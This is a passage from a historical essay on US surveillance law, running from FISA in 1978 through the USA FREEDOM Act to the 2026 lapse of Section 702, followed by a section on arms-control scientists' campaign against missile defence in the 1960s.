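Support for the inquiry had weakened by then. On December 23, 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and critics blamed the investigations, although a magazine, not the committee, had printed Welch's name. In January 1976 the House voted to keep its own committee's report secret. Church's committee published its 2,702-page report anyway. According to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021), Ford had wanted it to release only a summary. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee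 that year, and Ford banned political assassinations by executive order.

### Why Ford and Carter wanted a warrant law

Ford had decided to support a wiretap law a month before the Church report came out. Attorney General Edward Levi had drafted a bill with members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, particularly Kennedy. It required a judge's warrant for foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. The White House files on the decision contain little about civil liberties and a good deal about the practical advantages.

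Before a meeting on March 12, 1976, President Ford's counsel, Philip Buchen, listed the arguments for a law requiring warrants for intelligence wiretaps. Without a law, the courts would probably require warrants sooner or later. In *Zweibon v. Mitchell* (1975), a federal appeals court had already ruled that the government needed a warrant to tap the Jewish Defense League, a domestic group that had harassed foreign officials. Warrants would also make it safer to use the evidence in court and would protect companies that helped, which mattered because Western Union had stopped cooperating with some surveillance. Attorney General Edward Levi expected to collect more intelligence with warrants than without them, and thought judges would issue them "almost automatically" in appropriate cases.

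Henry Kissinger at State, Donald Rumsfeld at Defense and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, objected that these intercepts had always been for the president to decide. Buchen reported after the meeting that he saw no adamant opposition left, but the decision paper of March 16 still listed all three as opposed. The next day, Connor (1976) recorded in *Proposed Legislation on Electronic Surveillance* that Ford had sided with Levi. Slow resistance, which later worked well for the Army on Korea, would have been risky here because a court could have imposed stricter rules at any time.

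The strongest criticism of the 1976 bill came from people who wanted tighter limits. Senator John Tunney, the only member of the Judiciary Committee to vote against it, thought its definition of a foreign agent could cover someone who drove a real agent to an appointment. Walter Mondale, who had served on Church's committee, thought the bill would still have let the FBI plant an informant in King's organisation. The bill never reached the Senate floor.

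Jimmy Carter's administration returned in 1977 with a stricter version. Griffin Bell, the new attorney general, explained the changes in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978):

- The bill dropped a clause that had preserved the president's claim to an independent wiretapping power, and made its own procedures the only legal ones.
- The government would need a warrant to target the international calls of Americans in the United States.
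- Judges could reject an official's statement that a wiretap on an American was needed for foreign intelligence, if the statement was clearly wrong.

Bell also told the senators that a law would remove any doubt that proper intelligence work was legal. That mattered a lot to the agencies because the Justice Department had spent two years deciding whether to prosecute officials over SHAMROCK and the watch list. The department chose not to, partly because presidents and Congress had given them so much discretion for 35 years.

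According to *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 764* in Voteview, a database of congressional votes, the Senate passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act 95 to 1 on April 20, 1978. The House was much more divided. On September 6 it accepted an amendment that would have let officials approve surveillance of foreign persons without a warrant. The next day, according to Voteview, it reversed itself and rejected the amendment 200 to 176. The House passed the final version of the bill 226 to 176, and Carter signed it in October.

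Under the act, the president could no longer order a foreign intelligence wiretap on an American inside the United States without a judge's approval, except briefly in an emergency. Seven district judges, sitting in secret as a new court, would rule on requests. The act kept an exception for communications solely between foreign powers, and it did not cover Americans abroad. Senators had also planned charters that would define what the CIA, the NSA and the FBI could do. Joe Biden, then a member of the intelligence committee, thought Congress should write the charters first. The charters failed in 1980, after the Iranian hostage crisis and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made Congress more worried about weak agencies than about abusive ones.

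### The phone records programme

In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew the answer was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information.

Three months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified files. On June 5 the Guardian published one of them, a secret order from the court that the 1978 act had created. The order required a Verizon subsidiary to give the NSA daily records of all its customers' calls. The records included the phone numbers and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years. An analyst started with a suspicious number and looked up its contacts, then their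 contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, three steps reach 75 × 75 × 75, or more than 420,000 numbers.

The government relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records relevant to an authorised investigation. Since 2006 the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had accepted that practically every American's phone records were relevant.

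Within weeks, the House came close to voting to end the programme. Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, both from Michigan, proposed an amendment to the defence spending bill that would have cut off money for collecting the records of people who were not under investigation. The White House, the Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House all opposed it. The amendment failed on July 24 by 205 to 217, with 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats in favour. After that vote, the programme no longer had a bipartisan consensus behind it, even though the leaders of both parties still supported it.

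The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency in the executive branch, conducted the official inquiry after thirteen senators asked it for a study that the public could read. The board's job is to ensure that counterterrorism work is balanced with privacy and civil liberties, according to its chairman, Medine (2014), in *Statement of David Medine*. In January 2014 the board reported that the programme exceeded what the statute allowed, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA's Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful*, though two of the five members disagreed on that point. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Federal Civil Liberties Board To Issue Scathing Condemnation Of Bulk Metadata Program*, the majority objected that the government treated "essentially all telephone records" as relevant to essentially all terrorism investigations.

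The board's finding on the usefulness of the phone records did more political damage. Officials had told Congress that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. The board, whose members had security clearances, looked at the cases in which officials credited the phone records and found none in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the FBI might have found him without them. The dissenting members replied that a quick way to rule out an American connection after a plot abroad is valuable even if it stops no attack. That is a fair point, but a much weaker claim than officials had made in 2013.

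Barack Obama had already said he would end the programme in its existing form. His officials then proposed that phone companies keep the records and the NSA request specific ones. As in 1976, executive support was not enough to get a bill through Congress. In November 2014 a reform bill won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed.

In *ACLU v. Clapper*, decided on May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection. The judges did not decide whether the programme was constitutional, and they did not order it to stop, because the section was due to expire on June 1 and Congress was already debating it. The ruling helped the next bill by making a simple renewal much less attractive, since the government could no longer assume that the old wording covered the programme.

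The House passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 to 88 on May 13. The Senate passed it by 67 to 32 on June 2, a day after Section 215 had briefly expired, and Obama signed it that night. It did four main things:

- It banned bulk collection under Section 215 and two related powers.
- It required the NSA to get a court's approval and then ask phone companies for records connected to a specific term, such as a phone number, going no more than two steps out.
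- It let the secret court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases, and required the government to publish the court's major opinions, at least in summary.
- It renewed the rest of Section 215 and two other expiring Patriot Act powers until December 2019.

The act did not change Section 702, the legal basis for most of the other surveillance that Snowden had exposed inside the United States, or the NSA's collection abroad, which rests on an executive order. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, joked that if someone had told him this was all the NSA would lose from the Snowden affair, he would have said, "And this is it after two years? Cool!"

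### Leaks that did not lead to limits

The New York Times and USA Today had each exposed part of this surveillance years earlier. In December 2005 the Times reported that George W. Bush had authorised the NSA to monitor the international calls and emails of people in the United States without warrants from the court set up in 1978. The monitoring covered about 500 people at a time. In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress responded in 2008 by creating Section 702, which authorised much of the surveillance the Times had revealed, and by protecting the phone companies from lawsuits. The phone records programme continued for nine years after USA Today's report.

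The main difference was proof. In 2006 officials would not confirm the phone records story, two of the companies denied taking part, and USA Today conceded that it could not establish their role. No committee published an inquiry like Church's. Lawsuits failed because people could not show that the government had collected their own data. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 for that reason in February 2013, four months before Snowden's first disclosure. The ACLU was a Verizon customer, so the published order gave it the evidence earlier plaintiffs lacked. A leaked document can therefore help reformers much more than a better-reported story without one.

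The passage of time also mattered. In 2005 officials could still present the programme as an emergency response to September 11, and most members of Congress did not want to be responsible for ending it. By 2013 the programme was harder to present as an emergency measure, and many Republicans had less reason to defend it under a Democratic president.

The 1978 act came 46 months after Hersh's story, and the USA FREEDOM Act came 24 months after Snowden's disclosures. The 1978 act had to create a court and settle who could order a wiretap, while the 2015 act mostly amended existing law, and an expiry date forced a vote. The 1978 act also made a much deeper change, overturning the earlier consensus. The 2015 act ended one programme and left in place most of the powers Congress had granted after September 11.

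### What the polls showed

Public opinion doesn't explain the timing of either law. Gallup found that the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the FBI fell from 84 percent in the mid-1960s to 52 percent in 1973 and 37 percent in 1975, so most of the fall came before Hersh's story.

The first disclosures in 2013 changed public opinion little. In a Pew Research Center poll that week, 56 percent thought it acceptable for the NSA to track the phone records of millions of Americans, and 62 percent put investigating terrorism ahead of privacy, compared with 65 percent in 2006. Opinion shifted as the stories continued. In July, 47 percent told Pew that antiterrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties, up from 32 percent in 2010. Approval of the surveillance programme fell from 50 percent that month to 40 percent in January 2014.

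Public opinion moved back just as quickly. By September 2014, after the Islamic State had taken much of northern Iraq and murdered American hostages on video, 50 percent of poll respondents said that policies did not go far enough to protect the country, and only 35 percent said they went too far. Congress still passed the reform nine months later. By then the administration, the technology companies and many members of both parties had committed to a bill, and Section 215 was about to expire.

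### The case that disclosure did serious damage

Intelligence officials argued in both periods that the harm from exposure far outweighed the benefits of the reforms. The Federation of American Scientists' *FRUS on Investigating Intelligence in the 1970s* reports that Kissinger told the National Security Council in January 1977 that he saw no decline in the quality of analysis after the Church inquiry, but that covert action had suffered. The distinction makes sense because covert operations depend on foreigners who must trust Washington to keep their names secret.

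Clapper called Snowden's disclosures the most damaging theft of intelligence in American history. He told senators in January 2014 that terrorists were changing how they communicated and that foreign partners were cooperating less. In 2016 the House Intelligence Committee unanimously reported that Snowden had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of which had nothing to do with Americans' privacy. But in the summer of 2014 Michael Rogers, the new NSA director, had said that some groups had changed their methods but that he was not claiming the sky was falling.

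Outsiders cannot check most claims about the damage from Snowden's leaks, because the damage assessments are classified. Some damage is very likely, since a target who learns that the NSA can read a service will stop using it. But that harm came mainly from documents about spying abroad, while the 2015 reform resulted mainly from the disclosure of a short court order about American phone records. Snowden might have achieved the reform with a much smaller leak. The larger leak did more to involve the technology companies, which feared losing foreign customers and began lobbying for limits in late 2013.

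### Whether the reforms legalised more than they stopped

The 1978 act gave surveillance a legal basis it had lacked. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (1978) officially describes it as a bill "to authorize electronic surveillance". Unredacted's *The Documents behind the Birth of FISA* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, argues from the Ford papers that officials wanted legal cover for what they were already doing. The new court's record fits this argument. The court rejected eleven of the nearly 34,000 applications it received between 1979 and 2012, and it also secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records. The 2015 act can look similar, since in 2017 the NSA had 40 targets under the new phone records system and collected 534 million records, many of them duplicates.

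Supporters reply that a low rejection rate doesn't show that the court is a rubber stamp. Government lawyers drop weak applications before filing them, and the court's chief judge reported that it had required substantial changes to about a quarter of the applications it handled in one three-month period in 2013. More important, the 1978 act ended the practice of wiretapping Americans in the United States on the president's word alone. When the Times revealed the warrantless programme in 2005, critics could call it illegal because Congress had said that the act's procedures were the only ones allowed. The judges in *ACLU v. Clapper* could likewise rule that the phone-records programme violated a statute, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

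Both sides are partly right. The agencies accepted the laws because, in return for giving up some freedom, they got legal security, cooperation from companies and a public endorsement. The public gained more in 1978, when the practices that ended included spying on dissidents, than in 2015, when the government had already conceded most of what the law required. The NSA shut down even the narrower phone records system in 2019, after repeatedly receiving records that it had no legal right to collect. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million in four years and had given the FBI new information only twice.

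## How expiry dates broke the agreement on Section 702 surveillance

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 passed partly because an older power was about to expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which the 2015 act left alone, has always had an expiry date too. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In June 2026 Congress let the date pass, although the president, the intelligence agencies and the senior members of both intelligence committees all wanted the surveillance to continue.

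### What the law allows

Under the ordinary rules of the 1978 act, the government must show a judge probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. After the New York Times exposed the warrantless programme in 2005, the Bush administration tried to bring it under the surveillance court. In January 2007 the court approved a version that let the government choose its own targets. In May it insisted on ruling on each target itself, and officials complained of an "intelligence gap". Congress passed a 180-day stopgap that August and added Section 702 in July 2008, five months after the stopgap expired, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) recounts.

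Section 702 does not require a court ruling on each target when the targets are foreigners abroad. Once a year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court a certification, which sets out how the agencies will choose targets and how they will handle and search what they collect. If the court approves it, the agencies can pick targets on their own for up to a year and order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A target may have done nothing wrong, since the law also covers information about American foreign affairs.

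Section 702 surveillance collects Americans' messages when they communicate with foreign targets. If an engineer in Ohio emails a targeted supplier in Turkey, the agencies get those emails. They may not target the engineer, but they may search the stored messages for the engineer's name or email address without a warrant. The FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for tighter limits, told Congress in January 2026 that the FBI had failed to track all its searches, so the real number may be much higher.

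A warrant requirement would apply to searches of the collected data and leave the collection itself unchanged, so the supplier in Turkey would gain no protection. Before searching for the engineer's address, an agent would have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause, unless an exception such as an emergency applied.

### Whether agents should need a warrant

The agencies' best-known figure is that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on Section 702. That is a strong reason to renew the law but a weaker reason to refuse a warrant rule, because under such a rule the agencies could still collect and read foreigners' messages.

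As FBI director, Christopher Wray objected more directly that agents usually search for an American early in an investigation, before they can show probable cause. In *Section 702*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds the legal argument that the government does not need a warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can look at a suspect's tax returns without one. It notes that the surveillance court has sided with the government on this four times.

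The tax comparison is a poor one because taxpayers know that they are sending their returns to the government, while the engineer in Ohio doesn't know that anyone has a copy of the emails. No judge has ruled on the supplier either. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to hold that such searches generally require a warrant. The ruling did little for the defendant, a permanent resident named Hasbajrami, because the judge let the evidence stand, finding that the agents had acted in good faith. An appeal was pending in March 2026.

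Reformers also point to how the FBI has used the power. The Brennan Center lists baseless searches for protesters of various political views, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In response, the 2024 renewal added internal controls that require agents to give a written reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. Only the deputy director can approve a search for a politician or a news organisation. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, objected to similar oversight measures in a 2026 bill because they relied on the administration to report on itself.

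Goitein argued in an NPR interview carried by BTPM (2026) that a warrant rule should have no effect on the programme's value, because the government could get a warrant or use an exception. This conflicts with Wray's position, because if agents mostly search before they have probable cause, the rule would stop many searches outright. That would matter less if the searches rarely produced anything, and the FBI did cut them by about 95 percent between 2022 and 2024. The drop suggests that many were unnecessary, though it doesn't show that the remaining few thousand are.

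### How a deadline shifts the burden

Because Section 702 expires unless Congress renews it, its supporters have to assemble a new majority every few years. Its opponents can vote against renewal without agreeing on their reasons or writing a replacement, so Republicans who distrust the FBI can vote with Democrats who distrust Donald Trump.

The deadline also opens the law to amendment. The 2018 renewal required formal rules for searches, and the 2024 renewal banned the collection of messages that merely mention a target. But reformers who force a renewal debate may end up with a broader law, because its supporters can bargain too. In 2024 supporters widened the range of companies that the government can compel, added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, and allowed the data to be used to vet foreign travellers.

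Congress also softened the deadline by letting court orders already in force when the law expires continue until their own end dates. The court had approved a new one-year certification in March 2026, so the campaign group Demand Progress could tell congressional offices in *The April 20 FISA deadline is Fake* (2026) that collection would go on into 2027 whatever they did. Defenders of the law had relied on warnings that the agencies would "go dark", which became less effective as members learned about the certification.

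### The votes from 2008 to 2024

| Vote | President | House | House Democrats in favour | House Republicans against | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008, creating Section 702 | Bush | 293–129 | 105 | 1 | 69–28 |
| 2012, renewal | Obama | 301–118 | 74 | 7 | 73–23 |
| 2018, renewal | Trump | 256–164 | 65 | 45 | 65–34 |
| 2024, warrant amendment | Biden | 212–212 (failed) | 84 | 86 | none |
| 2024, renewal | Biden | 273–147 | 147 | 88 | 60–34 |

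Support in the Senate fell from 76 percent of those voting in 2012 to 64 percent in 2024. House support did not decline steadily, going from 72 percent in 2012 to 61 percent in 2018 and 65 percent in 2024, but the makeup of the opposition changed. Republican votes against the law rose from one in 2008 to 88 in 2024, while Democrats, most of whom had opposed it under Bush, Obama and Trump, backed it by a wide margin under Biden.

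Members' trust in an FBI run by their own party could explain the votes in 2018 and 2024, but not in 2012, when most House Democrats voted against a renewal that Obama wanted. The 2012 and 2024 votes also aren't directly comparable, because the 2024 bill contained more than 50 changes and lasted only two years.

The warrant amendment is better evidence of how members felt about the searches themselves. It failed on a tie in the House, so one more vote would have carried it. The idea was ten years old by then. In June 2014, a year after Edward Snowden's first disclosures, the House voted 293 to 123 to deny money for searching Americans' messages without a warrant, though the provision did not become law. A similar measure lost 198 to 222 in June 2016, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Support for a warrant has therefore long been large and bipartisan, but it has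 not grown steadily, and the Orlando attack was probably enough to take away its majority.

### How the law ran out in 2026

The 2024 renewal was due to expire on April 20, 2026. That month Republican defections defeated a five-year extension and then an 18-month one, according to WRVO's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Congress then passed a ten-day extension. On April 29 the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with new oversight measures but no warrant requirement. The Washington Examiner's *Over 40 House Democrats bail Johnson out on three-year extension* (2026) reported that Republican leaders had added a ban on a government digital currency to win votes, but 22 Republicans still voted no, and the bill passed only because 42 Democrats supported it.

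The Senate declined to take up the bill and passed another short extension, to June 12, which the House approved by 261 to 111. In return, Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who had questioned James Clapper in 2013, secured a deal to declassify a secret surveillance court opinion within 15 days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). But in the letter he read into the record, the leaders of the intelligence committee only asked the administration to declassify it. The court's March order was still secret in December.

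Then Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, resigned, and Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, to do the job temporarily from June 19. The director is one of the two officials who sign the annual Section 702 certification. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the law's firmest defenders, had voted for the three-year renewal, but he now warned that Pulte could in theory search for information on Americans. "It's a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old," he told reporters, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

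On June 11 the House rejected an extension of less than three weeks, to July 2, by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans against and seven Democrats in favour. Republican leaders had brought it up under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds, so it fell 80 votes short. At least 35 of the 42 Democrats who had supported the April renewal did not support this one. Their votes would have given it a majority, though not two-thirds. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had let his members vote as they wished in April. This time he rallied them against the bill, Sledge (2026) reported for The Intercept in *Hakeem Jeffries Finally Finds a Spine*. Hours after the vote Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as the permanent director.

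Section 702 lapsed the next day, but the surveillance continued. The Brennan Center calculates that the current certification runs until March 17, 2027. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, worried that phone and internet companies would lose their protection from lawsuits and stop cooperating. Himes said that nobody had tested the arrangement in court. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the law keeps both the orders to companies and the protection from lawsuits in force until the orders expire. It also describes a close precedent from 2008, when the surveillance court held that it could still enforce an order that a company had refused to obey, even though the order was issued under a 2007 stopgap law that had since expired.

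### The attempt to renew before the new Congress

The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which made Himes keener to renew the law quickly. He told The Hill that Congress should renew it in the lame-duck session, the weeks before newly elected members take their seats, because "it's going to be a very different 702" if Congress waited until 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Mark Warner, his Senate counterpart, joined him. Wyden, who opposes any renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to getting them.

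Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Politico that supporters planned to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which they saw as must-pass (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Congress had done this in December 2023, when that year's defence bill extended Section 702 by four months. More than 25 civil society groups objected on November 12 that members would get no proper debate or separate vote.

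The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, has nine divisions, none of them named for the surveillance act. One is the annual intelligence authorisation, where a renewal would fit most naturally, and the last is called "Other Matters". The headings don't show whether the bill renews Section 702, because an extension without reforms needs little more than a new date. The bill that failed in June mainly replaced "June 12, 2026" with "July 2, 2026".

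### An overturning or an accident

In June, neither chamber rejected the central rule of Section 702, which lets the agencies choose foreign targets abroad without a judge's ruling on each. Most of the law's critics in Congress don't reject that rule either, but they want a judge involved when agents search the collected communications for Americans. The law lapsed on June 12 rather than being repealed, and the lapse required two groups with different aims.

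Congress would probably have passed a third short extension, as it had passed the second six weeks earlier, if Pulte had not been chosen to run the intelligence agencies. The five-year renewal would very likely have passed in April if members who wanted a warrant rule had not opposed it, and his appointment would then have come too late to matter. Because the privacy coalition had blocked the long renewals, the law came up for renewal again in June, when even its Democratic defenders distrusted Pulte. NOTUS reported that most House Democrats had also opposed renewal without reforms in April, so his appointment mainly changed the votes of the law's supporters.

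Himes's renewed support for the law by November suggests that the distrust of one appointee was temporary. The older dispute remains, and the law's supporters can no longer count on passing a long renewal without settling it. Baumgartner and colleagues found that few of the policies they followed changed while the administration was defending them. Section 702 expired despite the administration's support, mainly because of its sunset clause.

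The lapse of Section 215 in 2020 shows that a surveillance power can end permanently without Congress deciding to end it. The USA FREEDOM Act had extended the power until December 2019, and Congress then added three months. The House passed a renewal with modest reforms in March 2020, but the power expired on March 15 before the two chambers agreed on a bill. In May the Senate came within one vote of the 60 it needed to require a warrant for Americans' web browsing and search records, and then passed an amended renewal by 80 to 16. Trump, angry that the FBI had wiretapped a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. House Republicans turned against the bill, some Democrats wanted stronger limits, and House leaders cancelled the vote. Congress never revived the power.

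As in 2026, privacy advocates and people who objected to how one president had treated the agencies, or how they had treated him, together stopped a renewal of Section 215 that large majorities had supported shortly before. But the agencies had little reason to fight for it, because the NSA had already shut down the phone records system, investigations begun before the deadline could keep using the old power, and the FBI had other ways to get many of the same records.

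If the Section 702 certification expires in March 2027 and Congress has passed nothing, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target covered by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The surveillance court received nearly 34,000 applications in its first 34 years, about a tenth of the number of people the agencies targeted under Section 702 in 2025 alone. Many of those targets would not qualify for an order anyway, because they are not agents of a foreign power. A week before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Such an order would reopen the question Congress tried to settle in 1978 of whether a president can authorise this kind of surveillance alone.

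## When organised experts change arms policy and when they fail

Members of the privacy board could dispute the NSA's claims about phone records in 2014 because they had security clearances and could read the files. In nuclear weapons policy, a group of scientists had similar access from the Second World War onward, and for about ten years after 1957 presidents often took their advice over the generals'. In 1967 Lyndon Johnson overruled them on missile defence. Some of them took the argument to Congress and the public, and in 1972 the United States signed a treaty that gave them much of what they wanted.

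### The arms control community

Political scientists such as Peter Haas (1992) use the term epistemic community for a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem, agree on how to test claims and what policy they want, and have knowledge that officials rely on. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes how an American epistemic community developed nuclear arms control, the idea that two enemies can make war less likely by agreeing to limit their weapons. Its members included physicists who had worked on weapons, such as Hans Bethe and Jerome Wiesner, and economists and strategists, such as Thomas Schelling. They disagreed about a good deal, and Adler sees them as several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, including people who thought a country could fight and win a nuclear war.

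Their most important belief was that neither superpower could protect its people from the other's missiles. Wiesner had reached this view in 1957 while working on a government study of civil defence. If defence was hopeless, safety depended on each side knowing that the other could always strike back, and a defence that seemed to threaten one side's ability to do so would push that side to build more missiles.

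The scientists' argument was useful to officials who could not easily have made it themselves. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, wanted to refuse a missile defence system that the Army and much of Congress were asking for. If he had objected only to the price, he would have seemed to be putting money ahead of American lives, but the scientists gave him grounds for saying that the system wouldn't save many lives.

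They also had access to presidents. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Dwight Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee and made its chairman, James Killian, his full-time science adviser. He then created a Pentagon post to supervise the armed services' research and gave it to Herbert York, a physicist on the committee. Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy both refused to deploy a missile defence after consulting these advisers. The community also trained young scientists to succeed its older members, through summer studies for the military, and three physicists, Wolfgang Panofsky, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, each chaired the committee's panel on strategic weapons.

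### How Johnson came to approve a missile defence

In the spring of 1966 the Senate added $167.9 million to the defence budget to prepare for producing an antiballistic missile (ABM) system, although the administration had not requested the money and did not spend it. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) traces the pressure on Johnson from that point. That November McNamara disclosed that the Soviet Union was building a missile defence. Pentagon leaks described a second, larger Soviet system, which later turned out to be for shooting down aircraft.

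Not all the experts opposed deployment. In September 1966 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, confined itself to technical questions but added that there seemed to be a need for a system (*Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense*, 1966). But in 1967, when McNamara brought to the White House everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research, six of the seven men told Johnson why they opposed deployment. The exception was John Foster, the research director at the time.

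Johnson was unmoved. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs went on television to argue for deployment, and the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that the administration would be responsible for any further delay. On September 14 Richard Nixon, who was preparing to run for president, threatened to make missile defence an election issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system, later called Sentinel, to stop the few missiles that China might have in the 1970s. He spent most of the speech arguing against building anything larger. He said that all seven advisers had opposed a defence against Soviet attack, but left out that six of them had also opposed one against China.

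The scientists faced a belief, common in both parties in Congress, that the country should have a missile defence as soon as it could build one. This was not quite a settled consensus, since presidents of both parties had resisted deployment for a decade and most of the senior scientific advisers still opposed it.

### The argument about decoys

Bethe had expected the decision. In June 1967 he gave a public lecture on the difficulties of missile defence, and after McNamara's announcement he got the Pentagon's permission to add material that had been secret. At a scientific meeting that December he spoke alongside Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. The publisher of Scientific American was in the audience and asked them for an article, which appeared in March 1968.

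They argued that an attacker could defeat the system far more cheaply than the defender could improve it. Sentinel relied mainly on Spartan, an interceptor with a range of about 400 miles that had to destroy warheads above the atmosphere. With no air to slow it, a metal-coated balloon travels as fast as a warhead there and can look the same on radar. Air resistance strips away the balloons once they enter the atmosphere, but the defender then has only seconds to respond. Sprint, the short-range interceptor for that last stage, could protect only a small area.

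Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles with one warhead each, and the defender has 200 interceptors that never miss. The defender stops every warhead and has 100 interceptors left. Now suppose each missile also releases nine balloons. The defender sees 1,000 identical objects, so 200 interceptors will destroy only 20 real warheads on average, and 80 will get through. Stopping them all would take 1,000 interceptors, while the attacker needs only 900 balloons. The attacker could instead put three smaller warheads on each missile. Then 300 warheads arrive, and at least 100 get through.

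Supporters answered that China's first missiles would be too crude to carry good decoys. Bethe replied that the Chinese would design their missiles with the American defence in mind. The argument about decoys was weaker against a defence of missile silos, because silos are small and very strong, and the defender can ignore any warhead that is going to miss. Bethe accepted this, and in the Senate in 1969 he called the components "well designed" and agreed with using Sprints to guard silos, according to Time's *The ABM*.

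Primack and von Hippel think the article probably did more than any other document to turn scientists against the system. Its readers could explain the argument at a town meeting, and the government's actions soon gave them a reason to do so.

### Nuclear warheads in the suburbs

Sentinel's interceptors carried nuclear warheads. Spartan's range was long enough for the Army to keep the interceptors far from any city, but Foster and his deputy, Daniel Fink, wanted sites close to several of the largest. Such sites made sense mainly as the start of a bigger defence against the Soviet Union, which McNamara had ruled out. Newell Mack, a graduate student in Seattle, noticed this and wrote to newspapers and city officials around the country to find the exact locations. His congressman put Mack's findings in the Congressional Record.

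In October 1968 John Erskine, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, read in his community newspaper that the Army might put Sentinel missiles on local farmland. He and some colleagues had been meeting over lunch for years to discuss arms control. According to *Stopping Sentinel* (1974), a chapter in Primack and von Hippel's book, they studied the system for two weeks and then called friends in the press. On November 15 Chicagoans saw two-inch headlines about "A-Missile Sites" in the western suburbs.

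The Army handled the protests badly. It refused to send anyone to a meeting in the suburb of Westchester, saying that information about the sites was secret. Nearly 400 people came, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the site. When the Army chose Libertyville, north of the city, instead, Foster and the general in charge of Sentinel flew in to reassure people. The general said that an accidental nuclear explosion was impossible. The Argonne physicists then read out a statement in the government's own handbook on nuclear weapons that one was always possible. More than 2,000 people attended a meeting in Reading, Massachusetts, and a former Army research official who was there warned Foster that Congress might have to cancel the system.

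In February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's new defence secretary, stopped work on Sentinel. On March 14 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, which used nearly the same equipment but placed it away from the cities, at first to protect missile silos in Montana and North Dakota.

Most of the physicists worried much more about the arms race than about an accident. They admitted that an accident was unlikely, but argued that it might be no less likely than a missile attack on Chicago. Their campaign succeeded by raising this secondary concern, and many of them feared that moving the sites would only make missile defence easier to build. But the campaign got the subject into the news. A Pentagon study of editorials found that newspapers that had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Argonne group's protest started. Charles Percy, an Illinois Republican and an early opponent of the system, was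 receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week, almost all against it.

### The 1969 hearings and the tied vote

In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee called no witnesses against the missile defence system, so William Fulbright, the Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, set up a subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee. In March 1969 it began hearing from former science advisers, including Bethe, Killian and York, who testified that even Chinese missiles could get past the defence and that building it could start a new arms race.

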